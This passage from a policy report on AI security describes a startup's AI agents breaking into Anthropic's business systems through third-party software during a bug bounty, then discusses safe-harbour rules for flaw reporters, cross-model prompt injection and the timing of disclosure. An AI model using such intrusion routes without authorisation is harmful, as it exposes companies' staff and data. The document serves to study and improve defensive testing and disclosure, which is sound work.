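Such a law could have cut the 29 days to one or two. It would not have addressed the flaw in the portal, because the planned duties apply to AI developers. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the review had found Australia's cyber defences to be strong, but that is hard to reconcile with a public server that carried out commands from strangers.

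### Cathedral and the rules of a bug bounty

In the Medicare case, an AI company accidentally found a flaw in someone else's system. In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral deliberately looked for weaknesses at Anthropic, an AI company. Cathedral said its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal systems through flaws in business software made by other companies. The two firms disagree about how serious this was and whether Cathedral behaved properly.

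*Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) summarises Cathedral's and Anthropic's accounts. Cathedral said the agents took less than 12 hours to find routes to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages. Anthropic said the researchers had first spent several days failing to break into its own software. It confirmed that they had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, including business contacts and basic user account records, but not customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights.

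The work took place under Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities. Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral maintained it had followed research standards, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*.

Both sides have an interest in how the intrusion is described. Cathedral is a young security company and gains publicity from a famous victim, and Yildirim notes that one of its founders was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic had good reason to make the intrusion sound small. Without a full record of what the agents did, an outsider cannot tell which side is right about the rules. But both agree that the agents got in by using other companies' software, which is what matters most to other deployers.

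The case is evidence for outside testing, because outsiders found a way in that Anthropic had missed despite its unusually skilled staff and strong models. It also shows why permission to test is complicated. A company can invite researchers to attack its own systems, but it may have no right to let them attack a supplier's servers, even if they hold some of its data. A bounty that excludes suppliers' software therefore leaves out a route that criminals will use.

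### Protecting people who report flaws

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules that would make such disputes less likely. It argues that the reporting of flaws in general-purpose AI lags well behind that for ordinary software, and it counts unsafe or unfair behaviour as a flaw, as well as security holes.

"In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough" proposes that researchers use a standard report that identifies the system and version, describes the flaw and explains how to reproduce it. It proposes that AI companies accept reports about a broad range of flaws and offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow published rules. It also proposes a shared centre to pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect.

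The shared centre addresses weaknesses that affect several suppliers at once, which are particularly common with LLMs. A prompt injection that works on one company's model, for example, may work on several others. If a researcher tells only one supplier, the rest remain exposed, and that supplier has little incentive to warn its competitors. The American clearinghouse could warn them if enough companies took part.

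An intruder who gets caught can abuse a safe harbour by claiming to have been doing research, so the protection has to depend on conduct that someone can check afterwards. A company could require testers to keep a complete log, stop once they have proved that a flaw exists, copy no more data than they need and report within a fixed time. With such a log, Anthropic and Cathedral could have compared the report with what the agents had done. These requirements would not have protected OpenAI in Australia, because it had no permission to test the portal and waited weeks to report the flaw.

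Protecting researchers from lawsuits does not compensate them for their time. Bounties pay only for success, so researchers are unpaid for every search that finds nothing, and GitHub's $500 bounty would cover very little of a skilled tester's time. Maintainers of free code libraries often cannot offer even that. Since thousands of deployers benefit from each repair, a fund paid for by large deployers and model companies would be fairer than relying on volunteers. The state could contribute for libraries that public services use.

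### Paperwork, early warnings and small firms

The hospital studies partly support the objection that mandates reward paperwork, since security investment seemed to achieve less under legal pressure. A minimum budget would be especially easy to meet without improving security. In Hastings and Sethumadhavan's formula, every pound spent adds protection, but a real firm could spend its 2% on products that nobody uses.

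A mandate can instead require something an inspector can test. Services Australia had a mailbox for security reports and a 24-hour operations centre, yet it took a day and a half to notice a warning about a server that strangers could control. It would have complied with a rule requiring a mailbox, but a regulator that sent a test warning and timed the response would have found the delay.

Early disclosure creates a different problem because it also informs attackers. One of the Langflow flaws came under attack about 20 hours after its publication, before there was an official fix. Suppose 1,000 firms use a flawed tool, and criminals who found the flaw on their own attack ten of them a month. Publication raises the monthly attack rate from 1% to 5% for firms that do nothing. If 90% of the firms disconnect the tool at once, five of the remaining 100 are attacked, half as many as without publication.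 If only half disconnect it, 25 are attacked. With these invented figures, publication reduces attacks in the short run only if more than 80% of firms disconnect the tool at once.

That condition is hard to meet, because nearly half of the reachable LLM services in Wang and colleagues' scan had a publicly known flaw. This is a reason to warn known customers privately first, telling them what to switch off without giving details of the attack. European rules partly follow this approach, since manufacturers report to authorities and affected users but don't have to publish the technical details. But a supplier that never has to publish can put off the repair indefinitely, so researchers need the right to go public after a fixed period, as Zero Day Initiative did with Langflow. According to Stanciuc, Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, says AI has cut the time needed to exploit a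 flaw from about two and a half years to about ten hours. If criminals can find flaws that quickly on their own, secrecy protects deployers for less time and the fixed period should be shorter.

Small deployers can do little about weaknesses in a hosted model, whatever the law requires of them. If 10,000 small firms each had to spend £5,000 on testing the same model, they would spend £50 million largely repeating each other's work, and none could change the model afterwards. The model company can test it once, far more thoroughly, and correct at least some of what it finds. Australia intends its AI Safety Institute to test new models as well, so that customers do not have to rely on the company's word. However, customers could become less careful about the permissions they give a model once it has passed.

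A small firm can still reasonably have duties of its own, such as limiting what each tool can access and reading its suppliers' warnings. These tasks don't require access to the model, and no supplier can do them for the firm.
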